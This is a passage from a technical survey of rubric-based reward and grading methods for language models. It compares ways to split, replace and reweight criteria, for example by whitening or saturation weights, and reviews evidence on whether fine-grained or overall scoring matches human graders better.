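A filter that catches 80% of duplicates lets about four through, and one that catches half lets fifteen through. This may help explain why, with equal weights, accuracy was lowest when the limit was twenty.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would not have fixed the problem with the sales email. Criteria for a case study, a metaphor and a list of technical steps have different meanings, so the filter should keep all three. They overlap because longer emails are more likely to meet each one, which can't be detected by comparing the criteria's wording.

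Shen and colleagues warn that if the rule for splitting is too aggressive, the new criteria may reflect quirks of the sample responses, such as their style, instead of lasting differences in quality. They call this over-decomposition. They try to prevent it with the overlap filter and the limit on rejected proposals, but neither prevented it in the email example.

They also warn that the filter comparing strong and weak models can fail when people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend switching it off or adjusting it then. For instance, if GPT-4o writes longer emails than Llama-3-8B, the filter could reject a strict word limit because the limit favors the weaker model. That may be how the 100-word limit disappeared, although the example doesn't show which step removed it.

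A related risk is that a criterion can separate responses reliably and still reward something the user doesn't want. Qian and colleagues chose among possible revisions of a rubric by how well each criterion separated six sample responses and how consistently two judges marked it. Of the criteria chosen this way, 17.8% failed a check of whether they suited the task. Checking the criteria's meaning first removed the unsuitable ones and gave the best accuracy, but that was only 49.9% on 750 hard pairs, no better than guessing.

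### Refining a rubric on pairs of strong responses

An older method starts from the responses that a rubric finds hardest to rank. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that training depends mostly on whether the reward ranks the best responses correctly. Let $u$ be a response's rank according to the rubric, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the response at that rank. After ideal training, the model's average quality is

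$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of responses carries 63% of the weight. A rubric that gets this tenth wrong does far more damage than one that confuses bad responses with terrible ones.

The method scores a pool of responses with the current rubric and selects the two highest-scoring ones. A language model then compares them and revises the rubric to distinguish between them, and the cycle can repeat. The revision may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. In the health rubrics, only 7.2% of the changes split a complex criterion and 4.4% removed redundancy, so the method mostly finds missing criteria.

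In one example, two responses correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tie at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for mentioning other nerves that the clot may affect. The first response meets both and the second meets neither, so the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

The same revision introduces an overlap, because the rubric already gave 3 points for the correct diagnosis and the new version gives another 3 for avoiding an incorrect one. The diagnosis now accounts for 22% of the score, up from 15%, although this doesn't affect the comparison because both responses got the diagnosis right. The model's instructions also don't specify which response is better, so a new criterion can favor the worse one.

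Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with five versions of the rubrics. The first two columns show how often rubric-based judgments matched GPT-4.1's on pairs of strong and weak responses. The last two show results for models trained on medical prompts, including how often GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to those of Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs | Preferred to Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
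|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised on one pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Revised on one pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Revised on four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised on four pairs from 16 models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

As the theory predicts, revision mainly improved the ranking of strong responses, and better rankings coincided with better training results. Ties counted as errors in the first two columns, so part of the improvement there may come from fewer ties. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that the two roles would share the same preferences. The score on HealthBench, which is more independent, rose by 5 points.

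Whether Chasing the Tail or RRD scores higher depends on who ran the comparison. In Shen and colleagues' tests, RRD with equal weights scored higher on both judging benchmarks and both training benchmarks. In the RubricArmor comparison, Chasing the Tail averaged 74.0% to RRD's 72.1% and scored higher on six of the nine sets. On the safety pairs, it scored 1.5 points below the prompt-only rubric, while RRD scored 9 points below.

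### Replacing criteria after they saturate

Both methods finish the rubric before training starts, so neither adjusts it as the model learns to meet more criteria. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric during training. It changes a criterion only when all eight responses in a group earn full marks on it, whereas RRD splits a criterion once three of eight responses meet it.

A language model compares the eight responses, replaces up to three saturated criteria with new ones about how the responses still differ, and leaves the rest unchanged. The judge then grades the same eight responses on the new criteria, and these marks count in the current update. In one group, every video script covered the elements the user had asked for, so the replacement criterion rewarded scripts in which one event explained the next. Tian and colleagues show the new marks for four of the scripts.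 One kept full marks, two got partial credit and one got none.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and scored the results on twelve fixed measures. Averaged over four training runs, the model scored 72.0 out of 100 when trained with fixed rubrics and 75.8 when trained with replacement rubrics that took off points for flaws in its current responses. It scored 74.0 with replacements that rewarded desirable qualities. In a small blind test, human raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed version in 13. The method needed 7.8% more calls to outside models.

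Fault-finding criteria worked better here than negative criteria did in the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that these criteria described flaws that actually appeared in the model's responses. They could also give partial credit, so a response could gain points by reducing a flaw without eliminating it. On general tasks the gains were smaller, from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on BiGGen Bench and from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on a writing benchmark, with one training run each.

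Because RARE keeps the number of criteria fixed, a rubric can't grow the way the sales email's did. But each new criterion gets the same points as the one it replaces, so a minor flaw can end up with the weight of a major requirement.

Replacement also removes criteria that might have become useful again. At the end of training, Tian and colleagues sampled new groups of eight scripts and graded them on both the old and the new criteria. At least one script lost points on the new criteria in 43% of groups, and on the old criteria in 34%. Many of the discarded criteria could therefore have distinguished between scripts again, and without them the model faced no penalty if it started failing them again.

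## Changing the weights instead of the criteria

A developer can also keep every criterion and change how much each one counts. This avoids discarding a criterion that may become useful again later. It can also handle overlaps that a filter on wording misses, such as those in the sales email's rubric, because weights can depend on the marks.

### Weights that allow for correlation

The correlation-aware weights that Shen and colleagues used with RRD are called whitened uniform weights:

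$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the marks, a table with each criterion's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Whitening converts the marks into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance. The method weights those quantities equally, and the formula gives the equivalent weights for the original criteria.

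Suppose three criteria have a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to them:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two criteria are interchangeable, so they get the same weight. Multiplying two equal entries by $\Sigma$ scales them by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ divides them by √1.9, or about 1.38. The weights are therefore about 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The pair counts 1.45 times as much as the third criterion, compared with twice as much under equal weights.

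For $k$ criteria that all correlate at $\rho$ with each other, the combined weight relative to one independent criterion is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the combined weight approaches √k, so near-duplicates still count more than once. A stronger correction uses $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, which removes the square root from the formula. The combined weight then equals the effective number of criteria calculated earlier, which approaches 1 for near-duplicates. The table shows both weights for a correlation of 0.9.

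| Near-duplicates | Equal weights | Whitened uniform | Inverse covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.33 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.31 | 1.10 |

Which correction is better depends on how informative each criterion is. The weights that minimize the bound on a judge's error are $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ lists each criterion's edge over guessing. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for training rewards. If every criterion has the same edge, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. The whitened weights of 0.73, 0.73 and 1 are best only if each of the two correlated criteria has 1.38 times the third's edge. With ten near-duplicates, each would need about three times the edge of an independent criterion for whitening to be best.

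Shen and colleagues don't know the edges, because estimating them requires pairs of responses with a known winner. They assume that after whitening no edge is negative and there is no reason to expect any to be larger than the others. Under those assumptions, equal weights on the whitened quantities give the best worst-case result. In effect, this assumes that a quality the rubric rewards repeatedly is more informative than one it rewards once. That may be true if the rubric's author kept returning to what matters, but not if a model wrote the rubric and generated paraphrases instead of new criteria.

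The correlation-aware weights beat equal weights in all of Shen and colleagues' main tests, but correlation may explain only part of the gain. The researchers also tried weights that a language model assigned to the criteria, and in the four judging tests these achieved more than half of the correlation-aware weights' improvement over equal weights. Unequal weights of any kind also break ties, which helps if ties count as errors.

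The best evidence that correlation matters comes from RRD's highest limit of twenty rejected proposals, which may let more duplicates through. At that limit, assigned weights raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by only 0.8 points over equal weights, while whitened weights raised it by 6.8. In training, assigned weights slightly lowered both models' BiGGen Bench scores relative to equal weights, while whitened weights raised them.

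### Why the covariance is hard to estimate

Each prompt has its own rubric, so a developer can't pool marks from thousands of prompts to estimate one covariance matrix. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the developer uses the eight sample responses that RRD generates. Eight responses can vary in at most seven independent directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. Unrelated criteria will also often match by chance. If only one of the eight responses meets each criterion, two unrelated criteria have a 1 in 8 chance of being met by the same response, which makes them look like exact duplicates. With 20 such criteria, about 24 of the 190 pairs would look like duplicates by chance.

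More responses reduce the error in the weights, but near-duplicate criteria require many more of them. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error in $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is proportional to the matrix's smallest eigenvalue raised to the power −3/2. For a pair of criteria with correlation $\rho$, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the bound about 32 times larger. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of responses, keeping the same bound would take about 1,000 times as many. The weights are thus least certain for the duplicates they are meant to correct. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix makes the weights more stable but moves them back toward those that unrelated criteria would get.

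The formula can also produce negative weights. Suppose 10% of responses mention nausea and 10% mention headaches, independently of each other. A third criterion, "mentions a side effect", is met whenever either of the others is. The whitened weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : −0.45, so a response that named only some other side effect would lose points for meeting the third criterion. Shen and colleagues define a rubric as having no negative weights, so a developer would have to correct the negative weight, for instance by setting it to zero.

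### Estimating one quality from all the marks

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which Yazdani and colleagues propose, replaces the weighted sum with an estimate of each response's overall quality. It uses the two-parameter item response model described earlier, but with a different curve:

$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a\,(z-b)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the response's quality, and $b$ and $a$ are again the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. When quality equals difficulty, a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion.

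1. A neural network reads the prompt and each criterion, and predicts $a$ and $b$.
2. The judge marks every response as usual.
3. For each response, RRT finds the value of $z$ that best explains its marks. A prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.
4. GRPO uses $z$ as the reward.
5. The new marks update the network, so its predictions follow the model as it improves.

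If RRT used the logistic curve common in educational testing, the order of responses would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they met. A criterion with $a = 2$ would count twice as much as one with $a = 1$, whatever weight its author had given it. With the normal curve, difficulty also matters. Suppose three criteria have $a = 1$ and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A response that meets the two easiest gets an estimated quality of 0.34, while one that meets the two hardest gets 0.25. Equal weights would give both the same score. At this level of quality, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence against a response than passing a hard one is in its favor. When quality is below zero, passing the hard criterion is the stronger evidence.

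Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 75.1% of criteria across four rubric sets after training with RRT and 73.4% after ordinary GRPO, a gain of 1.7 points. The differences for two other models were −0.2 and +0.1 points. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because only one of the three models gained more than 0.1 points and each setting had one training run. On HealthBench and a set of research questions, neither of which was used in training, RRT was ahead by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

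It is also unclear how much discrimination contributes. Yazdani and colleagues tested how well the model predicts a mark from a response's other marks. It gave a randomly chosen met criterion a higher probability than a randomly chosen unmet one 79.5% of the time when discrimination varied and 79.4% when it was fixed at 1.

The methods differed more clearly in answer length. RRT's median answer was shorter than GRPO's in all twelve combinations of model and rubric set. For Qwen3.5-2B, median length grew by 22% under RRT and 134% under GRPO, while the share of criteria met was almost the same. This suggests that RRT's answers had less padding, though no one judged the answers without the rubric.

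### Why duplicates are a problem for the quality estimate

Duplicates violate the model's assumption that marks are independent given quality, so the calculation in step 3 counts each copy as new evidence. If a response meets a single criterion with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, its estimated quality is 0.51. Adding an exact copy raises the estimate to 0.77, although the copy provides no new information. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that information doesn't add up across duplicate criteria and suggest modeling the dependence in future work.

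Duplicates can also distort the model's estimate of quality. A criterion appears discriminating if its marks follow the estimated quality, but that estimate comes from the same marks. A model fitted only to the marks in the lease example could treat clarity as the underlying quality and give little weight to the notice period, the criterion that best predicts the lawyer's ratings. RRT's network learns from many rubrics at once, so duplicates in one rubric should do less harm, but pooling won't help if most rubrics reward completeness repeatedly.

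### Weights that follow saturation

Other methods adjust the weights according to how many responses meet each criterion. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, use a simple version to train agents on tasks that involve several services, such as databases and email. The weight is

$$w = 0.01 + (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that meets the criterion. Suppose all eight attempts at a task update a customer's record, seven email the customer and two notify the manager. The weights are 0.01, 0.135 and 0.76. An attempt that does everything except notify the manager scores 0.67 with equal weights but only 0.16 with these. One that forgets only the customer scores 0.67 and 0.85.

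The new weights are meant to reward finishing the whole task. After initial training on successful examples, the model already met most of the easy criteria but often failed to complete tasks. Reinforcement learning with the new weights then added an average of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, though the model's score on one fell slightly. *CompoWorld* reports steadier gains with the weighting than without it, but most of the improvement came from the initial training.

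Focal Reward has the same aim but uses scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes/no marks. It first ranks the responses with fixed weights, then averages the scores on each criterion, counting the highest-ranked responses more. It multiplies each criterion's weight by $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the criterion's average as a share of the maximum score, and rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. A criterion with an average score of 5 out of 10 keeps a quarter of its weight before rescaling, while one with an average of 9 keeps a hundredth.

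Huang and colleagues trained three models with and without this adjustment, starting from either equal weights or weights assigned by GPT-4o. The adjustment raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.3 to 2.5 points in all six comparisons. The gain depended on updating the weights during training. When the researchers calculated the adjusted weights once and froze them, the average on four benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with equal weights (46.1) and well below the full method (48.6).

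The adjustment also made responses 17% to 32% shorter than training with fixed weights did, but they were still two to five times as long as before training.

A third group of methods gives the most weight to criteria on which responses differ. Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, does this moderately, while DIVA makes the weight nearly proportional to the variance $p(1-p)$. The next table compares the weights at different pass rates in a group of eight responses, relative to the weight of a criterion that half the responses meet. For simplicity, it uses the plain pass rate in Focal Reward's formula. The last column shows whitened weights for uncorrelated criteria.

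| Responses that meet the criterion | DIVA | *CompoWorld* | Focal Reward | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 1.98 | 4.00 | undefined |
| 1 of 8 | 0.44 | 1.74 | 3.06 | 1.51 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.51 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | undefined |

The methods differ most in how they weight criteria that nearly every response meets. Whitening gives these criteria extra weight because it is designed to equalize how much each criterion spreads the scores, while the saturation methods give them less. Focal Reward and *CompoWorld* also give the most weight to criteria that no response meets, even though, as *CompoWorld* points out, such a criterion can't distinguish between the responses.

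This weighting is risky when the judge makes mistakes. If no response meets a criterion but the judge credits one response anyway, that false credit gets almost the highest weight available. *CompoWorld* reduces this risk by using programs to check the final state of each task. Rubrics graded by a language model lack this protection.

Variance weights have a related problem, because a wrong mark can make responses seem to differ on a saturated criterion. In one simulation, Yazdani and colleagues corrupted marks on 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean marks. On medical rubrics at the 0.20 corruption level, the similarity was 48% with ordinary weights, 44% with POW3R and 39% with DIVA. A version of RRT that estimated each criterion's parameters from 48 responses per prompt reached 56%. But RRT did slightly worse than an unweighted sum when the errors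 favored longer responses, and such errors could encourage padding.

Focal Reward also depends on how harshly the judge scores each criterion. If the judge scores every response two points lower on one criterion, the differences between responses stay the same. But if the average falls from 8 to 6, the factor $(1-P)^2$ rises from 0.04 to 0.16, so that criterion gets four times the weight before rescaling.

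None of these formulas directly detects duplicates. Two copies of a criterion have the same pass rate, so they get the same weight and still count twice. The double counting fades only as the model learns to meet the criterion consistently. If the criterion is thoroughness, the model may have learned to write long answers by then.

### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric dropout hides a random selection of criteria during training, so that the reward doesn't always come from the same list. If it hides each criterion independently with probability $f$, a requirement expressed by $r$ criteria disappears from the reward with probability $f^r$. When $f$ is 0.3, that is 30% for one criterion, 9% for two and 2.7% for three. A repeated requirement therefore stays in the reward almost every time.

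Hiding the copies together as a block restores the probability to $f$, but it doesn't correct their weight, because all the copies count whenever the block is visible. In the earlier example of accuracy and thoroughness, response A is accurate and earns 2 points for it, B is thorough and earns 1 point from each of three overlapping criteria, and both are safe. With $f = 0.3$ and the same criteria hidden for both responses, the chances of each ranking are as follows.

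| Method | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide each criterion separately | 15% | 32% | 53% |
| Hide the thoroughness criteria together | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Hide them together and give them 1 point in total | 70% | 9% | 21% |

Hiding the copies as a block puts the wrong answer ahead more often than hiding them separately, because hiding them separately sometimes removes only one or two. The ranking improves only when the block also gets the weight the rubric's author intended. A developer has to know which criteria belong in the block, too.

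Hiding criteria also has a drawback. When Yazdani and colleagues trained with GRPO on a random half of the criteria to save money, the share of all criteria that the model met fell by 2.3 points. With RRT, training on the half expected to be most informative came within 0.1 points of GRPO with every criterion. These results don't directly test whether dropout is useful, because a model that relies less on the rubric might meet fewer criteria and still write better answers.

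### Calculating an advantage for each criterion

A different approach calculates a separate advantage for every criterion, then combines them. On its own, the separation changes nothing. If the algorithm subtracts each criterion's group mean and adds the weighted results, the total is exactly the advantage that Dr. GRPO would calculate from the ordinary score:

$$\sum_k w_k\big(g_{ik} - \text{mean}(g_k)\big) = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

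Here $g_{ik}$ is response $i$'s mark on criterion $k$, and the weights add up to 1.

If the algorithm also divides each criterion's differences by their standard deviation, a saturated criterion contributes nothing and no longer shrinks the influence of the others. But this division is equivalent to whitening with the correlations ignored, so it gives extra weight to criteria that nearly every response meets. The one response that misses such a criterion gets a heavy penalty, even if the judge was wrong.

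Duplicate criteria still count twice, because two criteria with identical marks produce identical advantages and both go into the sum. They also count twice when a method applies each advantage only to the part of the response that addresses the criterion, since both copies then reinforce the same passage.

### Keeping the author's priorities

Marks alone can't show whether a pair of correlated criteria is double counting or deliberate emphasis. In the chest-pain rubric, the criteria for calling an ambulance and not driving could have the same pattern of marks as "clearly written" and "easy to follow", and any method that uses only the marks would then have to treat the two pairs alike. Ratings from an independent expert could show how well each pair predicts a good response, but the rubric's author still has to decide how much a rare danger matters.

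Reweighting can also override priorities that the rubric's writer has already set. Huang and colleagues started with two sets of weights, one assigned by GPT-4o and one that weighted every criterion equally. The two sets were clearly different at first but very similar after the adjustment, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The adjustment mostly erased the starting priorities, so if experts had set them, much of their judgment would have been lost.

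The effect is most serious for safeguards. Suppose an expert gives equal weight to a warning against stopping a prescribed medicine and to a minor detail about its history. Seven of eight responses include the warning, and one includes the detail. *CompoWorld*'s formula gives the warning a weight of 0.135 and the detail 0.885, so a response could gain much more by adding the detail than it would lose by omitting the warning. MetaRubric avoids this by keeping its weight changes within narrow limits and preserving the order of importance.

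The example of accuracy, safety and thoroughness shows how much the choice of method matters. The author wants them to count in the ratio 2:1:1, but thoroughness has three criteria. The calculation assumes that those three criteria correlate with one another at 0.9, that the other criteria are unrelated, and that all have the same variance.

| Weighting method | Accuracy | Safety | Thoroughness, in total | Score of A | Score of B |
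|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's points for each criterion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Whitened uniform | 1 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Inverse covariance | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Author's points × whitening factors | 2 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Equal share for each category | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Author's share for each category | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Whitening reduces the weight of thoroughness but also removes the extra point for accuracy, so B, the wrong answer, still wins. Weighting by the inverse covariance nearly eliminates the double counting but still leaves B slightly ahead. Multiplying the rubric author's points by the whitening factors puts A ahead, but Shen and colleagues didn't test that combination.

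The category rows can be calculated without estimating correlation. In Yazdani and colleagues' formula for POW3R, each category of criteria has an equal share of the score, and the weights change only how that share is divided within the category. Adding criteria for thoroughness therefore can't increase thoroughness's share of the score, provided they are all in the same category. But equal shares don't reflect the view of the rubric's author that accuracy matters more, so A and B tie. Giving each category the share the author intended restores the original scores of 0.75 and 0.50. The author still has to decide which category each criterion belongs in, which is difficult for one like "includes an example", since an example can make an answer clearer as well as more thorough.

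## How much detail makes AI grading reliable

Weights set how much each quality counts toward the score, but not how many criteria a rubric should use to grade it. A category worth a quarter of the score could contain one criterion or ten. The better number is the one that makes grading more reliable and more valid. Grading is reliable if a response gets the same marks when the same judge or another judge grades it again. It is valid if the marks reflect the quality that the rubric's author wants to measure.

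### Consistent marks can still be wrong

Test designers often estimate reliability from a single round of grading, by checking how closely the items agree with each other. If the marks on $k$ criteria have equal variance and every pair correlates at $\rho$, the internal consistency of their total is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

KR-20, the measure that rose when the lease rubric gained a duplicate, is a version of this formula for yes/no marks. Ten criteria that correlate with each other at 0.5 score 5 / 5.5, or 0.91, which is usually considered excellent. But the formula has no term for quality, so if all ten criteria reward length, 0.91 describes how consistently the rubric measures length.

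Validity depends on something else. If the marks on each criterion correlate with true quality at $r$, the total correlates with it at

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

When $r$ is 0, the result is 0 for any number of criteria. The table uses $r$ = 0.2 and compares a rubric of overlapping criteria with one of more varied criteria.

| Number of criteria | ρ = 0.5: consistency | ρ = 0.5: correlation with quality | ρ = 0.1: consistency | ρ = 0.1: correlation with quality |
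|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

With ten criteria, the overlapping rubric looks far more reliable but follows quality less closely.

Repeated grading is also a limited check. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way each time would be just as consistent.

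Agreement between different judges is harder to achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 2,793 verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on research reports. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for reports from the weakest of three research systems and 0.40 for those from the best. If the same pattern holds in training, marks will become less reliable as the model improves.

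AI judges can also agree with each other more without grading more accurately. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording criteria for clarity without human data raised agreement among AI judges but not their agreement with people. The clearer wording may have led the judges to share an interpretation that the human graders didn't. The filter in *CalibratedRubric*, described earlier, did raise agreement with human labels, but it discarded criteria instead of rewording them.

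### Evidence for finer criteria

The largest reported gain from finer grading is on legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method that grades a response against an expert's reference answer. The reference separates required information from helpful extras, such as supporting cases.

1. The judge turns the required information into criteria and checks how many the response meets. This share is the recall, $R$.
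2. It splits the response into separate points and checks how many the reference answer supports. This share is the precision, $P$.
3. A formula called F2 combines the two and gives recall more influence:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

In one example, a response meets three of four criteria, so recall is 0.75. The reference supports four of the response's six points, so precision is 0.67. The resulting F2 score is 0.73.

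Legal experts graded 100 responses that five models wrote to 20 questions. The table shows how closely several automatic methods matched the experts' F2 scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge for DeCE and the single score.

| Method | What it scores | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap with the reference | 0.12 |
| Single score | Overall quality, from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker | Precision and recall, claim by claim | 0.38 |
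| G-Eval | Precision and recall, by general criteria | 0.42 |
| GPTScore | Precision and recall, by general criteria | 0.48 |
| DeCE | Precision and recall, by criteria for each question | 0.78 |

Fine detail can't be the whole explanation, because RAGChecker also divides answers into small claims and did hardly better than the single score. One difference is that RAGChecker weights every claim equally, while DeCE takes its criteria only from the required information. DeCE's rubrics also aren't especially long, with 979 criteria across the 224 questions in the full set, an average of 4.4 per question. Experts reviewed all the criteria and changed 12%, for example by tightening vague wording or separating a requirement about a statute from one about case law.

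The comparison also favors DeCE, because the experts produced their F2 scores by judging precision and recall too. A single score might reflect something F2 leaves out, such as a mistake that makes otherwise accurate advice useless, but the comparison would count the resulting difference from the experts' F2 score as an error. Only one expert graded each response, so the results don't show how closely two experts would agree.

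In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced rating scales with checklists of yes/no questions, and average agreement among 12 judge models rose by 0.45. The checklists differed from the scales in both the number of questions and the number of possible answers, so either could have caused the increase.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, compared judging with three possible marks and with two. When judges could mark a criterion as met, partly met or not met, their agreement with people averaged 0.55 on macro-F1, the accuracy measure described earlier. When they could only choose met or not met, it averaged 0.73. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating responses any better. But chance agreement is also more likely with fewer options. If all marks were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three options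 and 0.50 with two. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the improvement is smaller, from about 0.32 to 0.46.

Even a fairly small judge model can match people closely on specific criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators (two of the paper's authors) on 89.3% of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76.

### Evidence for one overall score

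The research organization RAND reached the opposite conclusion. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a language model as a judge. The simplest gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one score. Two others divide the work:

- Criteria decomposition has a language model turn the rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, then combines their scores with weights fitted to artificial examples.
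- The list-of-items method asks about each required item in a separate call and adds up the yes/no marks.

The remaining two methods leave the criteria in one prompt but have software rewrite it. Both often did worse than the original rubric.

The researchers used four sets of responses that people had already graded. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, BioTAQ contains answers to specialist biology questions, and TwistDNA tests whether AI agents can order DNA online. The table shows each judge's average error as a percentage, adjusted for the different scoring scales. The first figure in each cell is for the single rubric. The second is for decomposition on PERSUADE and HarmBench, and for the list of items on BioTAQ and TwistDNA.

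| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

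The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Dev and colleagues emphasize a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction is relative to weaker judges that also used the single rubric, so it mostly measures the difference between models rather than the effect of detail.

The results on HarmBench are the clearest. Three people each decided whether a response complied with the harmful request, and the correct score was the number who said yes. Decomposition replaced this one decision with nine smaller ones. A refusal should score 0, but a weighted sum of nine scores could give it a few points for something incidental. The fitted weights may also be to blame, as Dev and colleagues suspect that they suited the 85 artificial examples better than real responses.

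"Single rubric" doesn't always mean broad criteria, either. On BioTAQ, each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items. The judge saw that list under both methods, so the comparison was between one call and many.

Gunjal and colleagues also kept the criteria the same, and found that one overall rating worked better in training than a weighted sum. They set the weights in advance at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding an error. A judge that gives one overall rating can depart from fixed weights when a response has an unusually serious flaw. In the bicarbonate example, response B scored 0.55 despite recommending the whole dose at once, and a judge that identified the danger could have rated it near the bottom.

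Their other results favor specific criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse in training than criteria written for each prompt. In a separate set of runs, the trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge gave a plain rating, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used criteria written with the help of such references. So the reference added 7.8 points, and the criteria about 4 more. In another comparison, the model scored 34.9% with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full list. These differences are small for single training runs.

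### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from the standard that each study used.

| Comparison | Standard | What the finer method changed | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, law | Experts' own precision and recall | Criteria and scoring | Finer |
| Dev and colleagues, essays | Experts' overall score | Criteria and scoring | Overall score |
| Dev and colleagues, harmful requests | Three overall yes/no verdicts | Criteria and scoring | Overall score |
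| Dev and colleagues, biology | Experts' scores from a list of items | Separate calls and scoring | Depends on the judge |
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | HealthBench score after training | Scoring | Overall rating |

In the first three rows, the winning method resembles the way the experts graded. That resemblance would help it even if it measured quality no better than the other method. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, since training worked better with an overall rating even though HealthBench adds up marks on physicians' criteria.

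A fairer test would have experts grade the same responses both ways, then compare each AI method with both sets of grades. It would also need a third standard that favors neither, such as which of two responses the experts would rather give to a client. The lawyers' scores in *JudgmentBench* suggest that human marks on a rubric aren't automatically valid.

### The smallest meaningful unit

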